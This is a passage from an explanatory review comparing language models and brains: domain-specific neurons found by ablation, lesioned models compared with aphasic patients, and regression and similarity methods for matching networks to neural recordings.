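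Differences in circuit size limit these overlap figures. A circuit with 0.7% of the connections cannot have an overlap above about 0.24 with one that has 3%, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. But Hanna and colleagues also measured how much of each circuit the others contained, and found no clear division by that measure either. Functional circuits overlapped with formal ones even when the tasks involved no sentences. Circuits for symbolic arithmetic and for repeating a random token had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits, so the use of words in the questions alone does not explain the overlap. Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward blocks, but leaving out the connections common to all circuits lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

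Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they ran each circuit on the other tasks and calculated how much of the full model's performance it restored. The median was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the groups. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed a separate cluster. The same cluster appeared when they built circuits from whole components or from individual numbers in the components' outputs.

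Hanna and colleagues argue that transfer deserves more weight than overlap, because overlap counts a marginal connection as much as a crucial one. This is a good argument, but the transfer was weak. A circuit that restores 11% of the performance on another formal task is missing most of what that task needs. The results suggest that formal tasks share a few important connections rather than a whole network.

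### Four domains in larger models

In August 2026, Han and colleagues published a broader test of six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. Each task used pairs of similar problems with different answers. For example, a torch shines on charcoal or on a steel blade, and the model has to say whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light. In a social task, Ali wins or loses a competition, and the model has to say how he feels.

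Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to the artificial neurons in the feed-forward blocks and selected the top 0.1% for each task. They calculated overlap in the same way as Hanna and colleagues. Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

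They then had the model work on a second task and replaced the activations of the neurons selected for the first task with their values on the second task's alternative input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The table gives the losses in percentage points, and its last column comes from a mean-ablation check on a single model with 32 billion weights.

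| Neurons removed | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains | Same domain, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Language showed a double dissociation from both formal and physical reasoning. Removing language neurons harmed language tasks and spared reasoning, and removing formal or physical reasoning neurons did the reverse. For social reasoning, the difference across the six models was not statistically significant. In one example, a model that had lost the 5% of its neurons chosen for language still reasoned correctly about a heat-aged rubber band but made grammatical mistakes. When it lost neurons chosen for physical reasoning instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

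The replacement method makes some of this separation easy to obtain, because it removes only what differs between a problem and its alternative. "Ali won" and "Ali lost" have the same grammar, so neurons that track grammar will have almost the same activations on both. Swapping these values will do little harm, even if the model needs the neurons to read the sentence. Mean and zero ablation do not have this weakness. In the single-model check, using them to remove language neurons lowered scores in other domains by only 0.6 and 0.7 points, so reasoning could proceed without those neurons.

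But mean ablation also shrank the losses within each domain to between 1.8 and 8.0 points. Much of the original loss came from feeding the model information that pointed to the wrong answer.

### Whether the tasks alone could produce the domains

Tasks in the same domain also have similarities unrelated to reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks open with the same question and two worked examples, and three of the social tasks also begin with two examples. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the clustering using prompt similarity instead of neuron overlap. With the best of four similarity measures, the clusters' agreement with the four domains was 0.39, half the agreement found using neuron overlap. After correcting for prompt similarity, they found that tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains, although the effect was much smaller with the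 measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences.

These controls compare the questions but not the answers. Han and colleagues measured each neuron at the last position before the answer, where some neurons may only help produce a certain kind of word, such as a number or the name of an emotion. Arithmetic problems written in digits and in words shared many neurons, so the format of the answer cannot fully explain the results. Comparing tasks in the same domain that require different kinds of answers would show how much it explains.

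Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which handles most of the language tasks but fails at reasoning. Language still separated from everything else in that model, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate clearly from one another. This suggests that the wording of the tasks is not enough to create the domains, since GPT-2 should otherwise have shown them too.

However, the comparison cannot show that the ability to reason creates the division. GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer first for both a problem and its alternative, so attribution patching had little difference to trace. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models and had much less training. Following one large model through its training would show whether the division appears when the ability to reason does.

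### Why the studies disagree

Model size cannot be the main reason why Jamaa and colleagues found no reasoning units while Han and colleagues found some, because Jamaa and colleagues also tested four of the six models that Han and colleagues used. The methods also differ in important ways. A localiser selects units that respond to a contrast, while attribution patching also requires them to affect the answer. The localiser studies examined the residual stream, where the contributions of many neurons are already mixed, while Han and colleagues examined the neurons before this mixing. Arora and colleagues had found much smaller circuits when they measured units before such mixing.

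This difference probably also explains why removing language units ruined performance on every task in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study but left reasoning intact in Han and colleagues' study. Every later block reads the residual stream, so erasing part of it disturbs all later processing. Deleting a feed-forward neuron removes only one contribution to the stream.

Hanna and colleagues and Han and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found little overlap among language tasks (0.15 and 9.9%, respectively). Their results differ mainly in the overlap between language and other tasks, which was 0.11 in the first study and 1.0% in the second. Hanna and colleagues asked whether formal tasks overlap highly, as a single network would require, while Han and colleagues asked whether overlap is higher within domains than across them. Overlap among formal tasks can be low and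 still exceed the overlap across domains, so both conclusions can be true of the same network.

The measured overlap also depends on how many neurons are selected. Hanna and colleagues kept everything needed to restore 85% of performance, while Han and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.1% of neurons. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to 5%, the average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, almost the same as the 15% and 11% that Hanna and colleagues reported for formal tasks. A likely explanation is that a task's most influential neurons are specific to its domain, while the many weaker ones it also needs serve all kinds of tasks.

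The choice of language tasks may also have contributed. Five of the eight in Han and colleagues' study test agreement, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues had found to be unusually unified. Only two of the five formal tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study test it. Hanna and colleagues also used much smaller models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They expect such training to make little difference, but neither study tested the other's models, so model size may have had an effect.

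### Separate neurons and modules

The organisation that Han and colleagues call modular is a matter of degree. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, while tasks in different domains share about 6%. Even that 6% is roughly 60 times what chance would produce, because two random selections of 0.1% of the neurons would share only 0.1% of their members. The domains have no sharp boundaries, and no domain has one set of neurons that all its tasks use.

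Double dissociations alone do not prove that modules exist. A module should also have denser connections within itself than to the rest of the network, but Han and colleagues did not measure connections. They examined only feed-forward neurons, so the domains could still share attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words.

The correspondence with the brain's four networks is also looser than the names suggest. Han and colleagues note that many of their tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner, so they assigned each task to a network based on what that network generally does. The match for formal reasoning is doubtful in principle, because the human multiple-demand network responds to difficulty in any kind of task. A model's counterpart should therefore matter for hard physical and social problems too, but removing the formal reasoning neurons lowered performance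 by only 3.0 points outside their own domain. In this respect, the models seem more specialised than the brain.

The evidence is strongest for a division between language and reasoning, since ablating the language neurons had almost no effect on other tasks, whichever kind of ablation was used. The division among kinds of reasoning is less certain, especially for social reasoning.

### Why specialisation might arise

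The training of these language models did not penalise active neurons, so saving energy cannot explain why they specialise. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to combine logic, the characters' motives and the path of a bullet while following the grammar. If the same neurons represented all of these, the signals could get mixed up. During learning, a change to the weights that improves arithmetic can also damage something the model has learned about people. Separate neurons would reduce both problems. Brains face the same problems, which would explain why they and language models developed similar specialisation.

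Han and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, as when bats and whales developed echolocation independently. Language models are less clearly independent of brains, because they learn from text that people wrote. Much of that text is divided by subject, with mathematics in textbooks and emotions in novels. A model's neurons could specialise because the words and patterns that matter for one subject rarely matter for another, even if keeping the subjects separate has no benefit.

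Researchers could test the interference explanation by training a language model with a penalty for using separate neurons for different domains, similar to the penalty Leavitt and Morcos used against class-selective units. If separation protects against interference, the model should learn more slowly, forget more, or make more mistakes on problems that combine several kinds of reasoning.

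## Damaged language models compared with people with aphasia

Han and colleagues found that language and reasoning rely on largely different neurons in language models. Researchers can compare models with the brain more closely by examining different abilities within language. Brain damage rarely destroys all of a person's language. One patient may lose grammar and another the ability to find words, and neurologists long used such patterns to infer how the brain organises language. If damaged models showed the same patterns, the resemblance would go well beyond a general division between language and thought.

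### What patterns of loss can reveal

Aphasia most often follows a stroke, and it takes several forms. In Broca's aphasia, speech is slow, effortful and ungrammatical, but understanding is relatively intact. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech flows easily but makes little sense. Many patients fit neither description well.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture-naming test to explain what individual errors can also reveal. A patient shown a cat might say "dog", which is related in meaning, or "mat", which sounds similar. If damage can increase one kind of error without the other, choosing a word and assembling its sounds may be separate stages. But researchers defined the two stages using the same errors they cited as evidence that the stages exist, and they built both stages into their computer models.

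Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, trace the practice of damaging artificial networks to work on small networks in the 1990s. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a network and reproduced errors like those of deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people may read a word aloud as another with a related meaning, such as "river" for "ocean". In 1993, David Plaut and Shallice showed that graded damage can produce a double dissociation in a network without separate modules.

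Two tasks can dissociate even when both use the same parts. Suppose each task uses parts A and B and succeeds if it receives at least half of its normal signal. Task 1 gets 70% of its signal from A and 30% from B, and task 2 gets the reverse. Removing A leaves task 1 with 30%, so it fails, while task 2 keeps 70% and succeeds. Removing B does the opposite. The language and reasoning neurons that Han and colleagues identified could also differ only in how much they contribute to each task.

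### Lesions that resemble a diagnosis

Modern language models are better test cases in one respect, because nobody designed them to imitate a disorder. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, used OLMoE, a model with 16 layers and 64 experts (alternative feed-forward blocks) per layer. They replaced one expert's weights with random values, tested the model, restored the expert and repeated this for the others. They chose random values over zeros because injured brain tissue often remains active.

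Wang and colleagues' semantic test compared the model's ratings of how similar two sentences are with people's ratings, and the intact model's correlation was 0.57. In the grammar test, the model had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, which it did 75.4% of the time (chance is 50%). Of 1,024 experts, 551 lowered the semantic score when damaged individually. For grammar the number was 1,020, so nearly every expert counted as relevant, though most had tiny effects. Four experts were among the 15 whose damage lowered the score most in each test, and the team left these four out of the larger lesions to make the lesions more specific.

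Damaging the top 10% of the semantic experts reduced the correlation to 0.11, and damaging the top 10% of the grammar experts reduced accuracy to 57.4%. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, a semantically damaged model talked fluently about "the process of a process", which resembles Wernicke's aphasia. The grammatically damaged model repeated "classic" five times before "peanut butter and jelly sandwich". Wang and colleagues compare this with a Broca's patient who repeated fragments such as "the bread", but the model repeated one word within a long answer, which is a doubtful match for the short, halting speech of Broca's aphasia.

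The study reports how each lesion affected the ability it targeted, but not whether it spared the other. It also reports no comparison with random lesions of the same size. The results therefore do not establish a double dissociation.

Wang and colleagues then kept the damaged experts fixed and trained the rest on everyday dialogues. The grammar score rose to 65.4%, but the semantic correlation reached only 0.21. Training on the same kinds of question as the tests raised the scores to 98.9% and 0.62, both above those of the intact model. Some of this improvement must be new learning about the tests, since recovery alone could not take a model past its original level.

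The group added random lesions and a clinical test in a second study. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared OLMoE with OLMo, a similar model without experts. They trained copies of each on speech from patients with Broca's aphasia (313 samples) or Wernicke's aphasia (63 samples), and scored each component by

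importance = Σ |g × w|, summed over its weights and all training steps,

where w is a weight and g is the gradient of the error with respect to it. They then went back to the original models and damaged the highest-scoring 0.5% to 2% of components.

The researchers measured the damage with a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test scored from 0 to 100. Scores below 93.8 count as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even a slight decline could put them in the aphasic range. Targeted lesions consistently lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more damage than the Broca lesions, while in OLMo the two led to similar final scores.

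The random lesions show that the selected components matter more than average, but not that they matter for a particular kind of aphasia. Components that are important for learning patients' speech may be important for producing any English. Selecting components in the same way using healthy people's speech would test this. The clinical score cannot link the components to a particular kind of aphasia either, because it measures severity, not type.

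Wang and colleagues used a separate classifier to check the aphasia type of outputs from the copies trained to imitate patients, and it assigned 80–95% of them to the intended diagnosis. For the damaged models, they give answers to the question "How are you today?" OLMoE with a Broca lesion replied "Yes", and OLMo with a Wernicke lesion replied "You are not an AI model." Such short answers could fit several diagnoses.

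Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, found Wernicke's aphasia slightly easier to reproduce than Broca's. They had a Chinese language model describe a picture that 51 Mandarin-speaking patients had also described. When they damaged a whole layer or attention head, the model's descriptions were closer in meaning to those of Wernicke's patients (0.63 on a similarity measure) than to those of Broca's patients (0.60).

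Wang and Li also damaged the most influential 1% of weights in each of 224 parts of the model. The output resembled Broca's aphasia for 16 parts and Wernicke's for five. They conclude that Broca's aphasia is harder to simulate, because it took damage to more parts. But if damage to any one of the 16 parts was enough, Broca's aphasia seems easier to simulate. Damage to three other parts produced output that matched global aphasia, a severe loss of all language abilities, but this output was random symbols. The model may simply have lost the ability to write Chinese characters.

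### Recording symptoms one by one

*The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that records each symptom separately, because a single label such as "Broca-like" doesn't show which symptoms are present or how often they occur. The test includes short pieces of writing, questions about words and sentences, and exact repetition. Raters mark symptoms in the writing as present or absent, including anomia (difficulty finding words), invented words, missing grammatical words and inappropriate repetition.

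In their 2026 study, Roll and colleagues applied the battery to five models with about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time:

W̃ = W ⊙ M, where each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise.

Here W is the original matrix, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by the matching entry of M. At a severity s of 0.5, about half of the weights become zero. Roll and colleagues used severities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

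Each layer has seven such matrices. In the attention part, the query and key matrices determine which earlier words the model uses, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. In the feed-forward part, the gate and up matrices set the activations of the units, and the down matrix turns these into a contribution to the residual stream. The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 scored outputs. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled up to 21 symptoms in each output. It also labelled 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, with 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

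Feed-forward lesions caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs, and attention lesions in 56.8%. To compare the mix of symptoms as well, Roll and colleagues calculated a distance,

d = √Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²,

where pₖ and qₖ are the rates of symptom k after feed-forward and attention lesions in the same layer of the same model, at the same severity. Averaged over all such comparisons, the distance was 3.73 percentage points. More than half of the sum under the root came from one symptom, unclear meaning, which was 2.72 points more common after feed-forward lesions. Distances are never negative, so chance alone would produce some distance. But when Roll and colleagues randomly reversed the differences in the 360 matched comparisons, a distance this large appeared only about four times in 10,000.

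The difference is reliable on average, but small. Increasing the severity by one step typically changed the symptoms by about as much (3.68 points). A classifier given the symptoms of a single lesion in an unfamiliar model could tell attention from feed-forward damage only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing whole matrices increased the difference to 8.05 points.

To check that the results did not depend on using zeros, the team also replaced weights with their matrix's average. The results were similar, but this was a weak check because the average was so close to zero that the replacement weights were only 0.2% of the size of the originals.

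### Depth and model size

Damage to early layers had the largest effects, and damage beyond about 70% of the way through a model caused almost no symptoms. Models most often omitted word endings and grammatical words after damage to the first layers, and several problems with meaning occurred mainly after damage to the first half. Sound-like errors and false starts were most common after damage about 60% of the way through. Roll and colleagues suggest that early layers may determine meaning and grammar, while later layers determine the details of the wording. The late peaks are less certain, because the analysis scaled each symptom to its own maximum and sound-like errors appeared in only 0.2% of outputs on average.

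Training to follow instructions reduced the number of symptoms by 81% but left their relative frequencies much the same. In a model with seven billion weights, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. When the team damaged several layers together, removing a quarter of the gate weights caused repetition loops in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% when key weights were removed. Self-repair may have hidden the effects of damage to a single layer, or the damage may have had less effect because one layer is a smaller part of a larger model. This test was small and did not repeat the full experiment.

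### How far the scorer can be trusted

The symptom counts depend on the judgement of Gemini. In developing the battery, Roll and colleagues compared its ratings with those of speech-language pathologists, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Gemini agreed with the pathologists' majority view almost as much as the pathologists agreed with one another, but the pathologists often disagreed. κ measures agreement beyond chance. If two raters agree on 80% of texts and chance would give 72%, κ is 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29. Weighted by how common each symptom was, κ was 0.286 among the pathologists and 0.255 between Gemini and their majority view. Without the weighting, Gemini would have scored 0.79, because symptoms that never occurred, and that it never reported, would have counted as perfect agreement.

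Some details of the 2026 results depended on which model scored the outputs. When a second model, Gemma 4, scored a sample of them, the difference between key and feed-forward lesions was about the same size as with Gemini (9.9 and 9.2 points). But different symptoms made up the difference, and the directions of the two differences were negatively related (−0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1). Scores from a third model, Qwen, barely agreed with Gemini's. Simple measurements of the text, such as the share of repeated words, also distinguished the two kinds of lesion. Attention and feed-forward damage therefore probably have different effects, but it is much less certain that each causes the particular symptoms listed for it.

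### Damaged models and patients' speech

Roll and colleagues found larger differences between people and models than between kinds of lesion. The table gives the average percentage of texts with each symptom in stories from AphasiaBank and in the models' answers to open-ended prompts.

| Kind of symptom | AphasiaBank stories | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
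| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Sound | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, set phrases, straying off topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

The last column matters most because damaged models, on average, behaved almost like intact ones, so most of their repetition and straying did not come from the damage. The models were set to always choose the most probable next word, which encourages loops. The averages also include many late-layer lesions that had almost no effect. Comparing patients only with severely damaged models would be a fairer test of how often symptoms occur.

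The combinations of symptoms differed too. Pathologists, rather than Gemini, had rated 306 human texts and 255 texts from damaged models during the battery's development. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms correlated above 0.2, compared with three pairs in the models' texts. Fifty human texts fitted the definition of a classical type of aphasia, but none of the models' texts did.

In another test, which did not use symptom ratings, Roll and colleagues measured the probability that one of the models assigned to the words of 50 people with aphasia and 50 without. If damage made the model's language more aphasic, the words of people with aphasia should have become relatively more probable. The intact model assigned them lower probabilities than the words of people without aphasia, and two different lesions left this gap about the same size, relative to the variation between texts.

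Even so, some lesions resembled some diagnoses. Roll and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the relative sizes of the numbers in two lists and ignores their overall size. For example, symptom rates of 20% and 10% have a perfect similarity of 1 with rates of 2% and 1%. After subtracting average rates, they found that anomic aphasia, in which the main problem is finding words, was most similar to damage in the key matrix (0.81). Broca's aphasia was closest to gate damage (0.67) and Wernicke's to up damage (0.59).

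Only the match with anomic aphasia remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The speech of people without aphasia was also closest to damage to the key matrix, with a similarity of 0.70, so even this match may partly reflect mild impairment rather than a specific problem with words. For Wernicke's aphasia, the similarities to damage in each of the seven matrices were between 0.47 and 0.59, so the choice of a best match is nearly arbitrary.

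The two groups can both be right because they tested different kinds of resemblance. Wang and colleagues looked for the diagnosis that a damaged model most resembles, and some diagnosis will always be closest. Roll and colleagues looked at whether the model has the same symptoms as patients, at similar rates and in similar combinations, and it mostly does not. Using models to infer how the brain is organised requires the kind of resemblance that Roll and colleagues tested.

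Roll and colleagues suggest that human aphasias reflect the particular organisation of the brain, and are not just the result of damage to any language system. Their lesions provide limited evidence for this, because a stroke destroys neighbouring tissue, which often has related functions, while a random mask removes weights from all over a matrix. Other lesions might produce more human-like symptoms. A natural next test would be to apply the full symptom battery to the targeted lesions of Wang and colleagues.

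Some symptoms of aphasia cannot appear in a text-only model. The battery leaves out slow or halting speech, pauses and problems controlling the speech muscles, even though effortful speech is a defining feature of Broca's aphasia. It counts sound errors only if they appear in the spelling, such as "coffah" for "coffee".

### Matching individual patients

Models that accept images can take the picture-naming tests that clinicians use. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged LLaVA 1.6, whose language part has 13 billion weights, by adding random noise to the weights of one layer. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and amount of noise, and ran each with 50 random draws. For each of 278 patients, they then searched for the run that best matched the patient's numbers of correct answers,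 failures to answer and five kinds of error.

For 97.8% of patients, at least one of the 200,000 runs matched six or more of the seven numbers to within the normal variation between two tests of the same person. With that many runs, some could match by chance. To check this, Yang and colleagues drew only five settings at random, which matched 34.9% of patients this well. They also generated artificial results that kept the range of each number but removed the relationships between the numbers, and five of those matched 25.8%. The real settings did better, so the combinations of errors carry some information. But a search through 200,000 artificial results might have matched far more patients than five did.

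The model rarely replaced a word with a similar-sounding real word. Even in the most susceptible layer, this happened in about 8.4% of answers, compared with 38% in the patients for whom it was the main error.

The later study of 88 patients examined whether the model and the patients had trouble with the same pictures. Yang and colleagues predicted that the two would make errors of meaning on the same pictures but not errors of sound, because the model has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. Across 175 pictures, the correlation between the model and the patients was 0.50 for correct answers and 0.32 for errors of meaning. It was not significant for similar-sounding real words (0.11) or for invented words unlike the target (0.08).

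This fits the prediction, but the two kinds of error are not clearly separated. The plausible range of the correlation for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46) overlaps with the range for similar-sounding words (−0.04 to 0.26). Invented words that resembled the target had a correlation of 0.35, although they are also sound errors. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction for that group. The patients and the model tended to find the same pictures difficult, but they failed to name them in different ways. Apart from failures to answer, the most common error on a picture was never the same for the patients and the model. On difficult pictures, patients tended to produce a similar-sounding word or a distorted version of the right one, while the model gave no answer or an unrelated invented word.

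## Similarities in activity and spatial layout between networks and brains

Damaged language models mostly fail in different ways from people with aphasia, but intact networks and brains could still process information similarly. To test this, researchers give a network and a brain the same images or sentences and compare their activity.

### Predicting brain recordings by regression

Nobody knows in advance which unit of a network, if any, corresponds to which neuron. Regression avoids the problem by looking for a weighted sum of many units that rises and falls with a neuron's response. The usual procedure has five steps:

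1. Present the same images to an animal and to the network. Record the neuron's response y to each image and the activations a₁, a₂, … of the units in one layer.
2. Set some of the images aside. On the rest, find the weights w and the constant b that bring the prediction ŷ = b + Σ wⱼaⱼ closest to y.
3. Use the same w and b to predict the responses to the images set aside.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the recorded responses.
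5. Divide this correlation by the noise ceiling, the highest value that a perfect model could reach.

The weights w are fitted for the comparison, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* calls this extra layer of weights a "mapping model". Because a layer often has more units than there are images, many sets of weights could fit the first group of images perfectly but fail on the second. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which minimises Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣwⱼ² and so penalises large weights.

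Researchers divide a model's raw correlation by a noise ceiling because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same image appears, and no model can predict that variation. They estimate the ceiling from repeated presentations of the same images. If the raw correlation is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.75, the corrected score is 0.80. The square of this score is the share of the explainable variance that the model accounts for, which is 64% in this example.

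*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) established the approach for vision. The study tested many candidate networks against the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Networks that were better at sorting images into categories were also better at predicting the responses of individual recording sites. According to *STSBench*, later studies found that the stages also matched in order, with early layers best predicting the first visual area of the cortex, V1, and later layers best predicting higher areas.

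### Representational similarity analysis

The second method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitted weights. It compares which stimuli produce similar activity in each system. The researcher records each system's activity pattern for every stimulus, calculates the distance between the patterns for every pair of stimuli within each system, and correlates the two lists of distances.

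Suppose an experimenter records two neurons and three units while presenting pictures of a cat, a dog and a car.

| Stimulus | Two neurons | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (5, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Dog | (5, 2) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Car | (2, 5) | (6, 4, 3) |

The distance between cat and car in the brain is √(3² + 4²) = 5. In the network it is √(4² + 4² + 2²) = 6. The three distances (cat–dog, cat–car, dog–car) are 1, 5 and 4.2 for the brain and 2, 6 and 4.9 for the network. The two lists have a correlation above 0.99, although no unit matches any neuron and the systems differ in size. A second network with distances of 6, 2 and 5 would place the cat closer to the car than to the dog, and its correlation with the brain would be −0.81. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 100 stimuli give 4,950 pairs.

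*Neural computations in prosopagnosia* used the method on a patient known as PS, who lost the ability to recognise faces after brain damage. Compared with other people's, her brain activity was more similar to the early layers of an image network and less similar to the later layers. This roughly indicates the stage at which her visual processing departs from normal.

### Scores for vision and language

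Corrected scores for vision are often high. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports peak scores of 0.95 for V4, an intermediate visual area of the monkey brain, and 0.88 for inferior temporal cortex, both from a network trained only to classify objects.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model that accepts images, sound and text. The brain data came from eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers fitted the weights on images each seen by only one person and tested them on 1,000 images shown to everyone. Across 12 regions that respond to faces, places, bodies or words, the corrected scores ranged from 0.60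 to 0.82, so the model accounts for roughly a third to two thirds of the explainable variance.

For language, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, report an average correlation of 0.80 over four sets of brain recordings, using a model the size of GPT-2 small. They also cite earlier work in which the strongest models accounted for nearly all the explainable variance in some data sets. Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design*, describe a pattern like the one in vision. Models that predict the next word better also tend to predict brain activity during language processing better, though the paper cites exceptions in both fields.

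The score also depends on which sentences are tested. The Transmitter describes a study by Eghbal Hosseini and Evelina Fedorenko, who looked for sentences that different language models represent differently. None of the models matched the human brain data on those sentences, though they did match it on sentences that they represented alike. An average over ordinary text can therefore hide a class of sentences on which every model fails.

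### Features that appear in both systems

Some similarities between brains and networks are visible in individual neurons and units. Many neurons in V1 respond strongly to edges at one angle and weakly to edges at other angles. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, measured how common this tuning is. They found it in about 45% of neurons in macaque V1 and 35–50% of units in an early layer of a trained image network, but only 1–3% of units in untrained networks. Both the monkeys and the trained networks also had more neurons or units tuned to horizontal and vertical edges than to slanted ones.

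Nobody programmed these edge detectors, so the networks and the brain each arrived at the same feature. The detectors are also easy to obtain. Margalit and colleagues found that training on noise or simple artificial patterns still produced an early layer organised like V1, but did not produce the organisation of later visual areas. A network with brain-like edge detectors may therefore differ from the brain in all its later layers.

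*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes neural networks trained to track their position by adding up their own movements. These networks develop the same kind of mechanism that biologists have found in flies and mammals, in which a patch of activity shifts across a group of neurons as the animal moves.

Whittington and Dorrell argue that a few shared constraints explain such matches. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. For example, two neurons might have to represent two independent quantities, x and y, which each vary between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents x alone can fire at the rate x + 1. A neuron that represents an equal mixture, (x + y)/√2, has to add 1.41 to avoid a negative rate, so its average rate is 41% higher for the same amount of variation. Representing one quantity per neuron therefore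 requires less activity, whether the neurons are biological or artificial. In artificial networks, units that turn negative sums into zero meet the first constraint, and penalties on large weights during training act somewhat like the second. Whittington and Dorrell concede that their thesis is far from proven, particularly in vision, where nobody knows exactly which problem the brain is solving.

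### Objections to prediction scores

In 2022 Bowers and colleagues argued that high scores are weak evidence that a network works like the visual system, because the experiments rarely test what produces the score. For example, image classifiers tend to rely on texture, while people rely more on shape. Shape and texture go together in natural photographs, so a network that detects only fur could predict the activity of a neuron that responds only to the outline of a cat.

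Researchers can separate the two explanations with stimuli such as a cat-shaped outline filled with elephant skin. They have also used networks to design images that should activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, and then tested these images on animals. Tuckute and colleagues cite several studies in which this gave precise control over neural activity. That result is harder to explain by coincidences in a fixed set of photographs, because the new images need not share those coincidences.

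Regression can also match a neuron that no individual unit resembles. Suppose a neuron responds only to faces, one unit responds to faces plus the colour red, and another responds only to red. Neither unit behaves like the neuron, but subtracting the second unit's response from the first's predicts the neuron's response perfectly. Supporters of regression can reply that real neurons also add and subtract their inputs, so the next brain area could use any information that a weighted sum can extract. But regression then measures which information is available and reveals little about how the units divide it up. Networks whose activity varies in more independent ways also give regression more to combine. In 2024 Elmoznino and Bonner found that this variety correlates strongly with a network's position on Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to the brain.

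Margalit and colleagues used a stricter test that paired each voxel with a single unit. Several differently trained networks had scored about the same under regression, but their scores differed clearly under one-to-one pairing.

A third concern is that some similarity comes from a network's design alone. A convolutional network with random weights already combines small patches of an image into larger ones, much as the visual system does. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* found that this architecture produced some resemblance to the human brain without training. However, the order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas only after training on real-world categories.

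How much training improves the match between networks and brains depends on the measure. Margalit and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare how networks and people respond to faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement was 0.72–0.75 between two people, 0.65–0.68 between people and an ordinary trained network, and 0.11–0.14 between people and an untrained one. Five categories make a coarse test, but on this measure the network's design alone clearly cannot account for the match.

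The most serious objection is that very different mechanisms can predict brain activity similarly well. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI data from four visual areas. One network predicted all four areas through a single series of layers, while another had a separate branch for each area. Both predicted brain activity accurately, but only the first developed a sequence of stages like the one usually attributed to the visual system. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* likewise found that networks trained only on brain data rivalled the best networks trained on visual tasks. That study used prediction only as a check and relied on other analyses to examine what the networks had learned.

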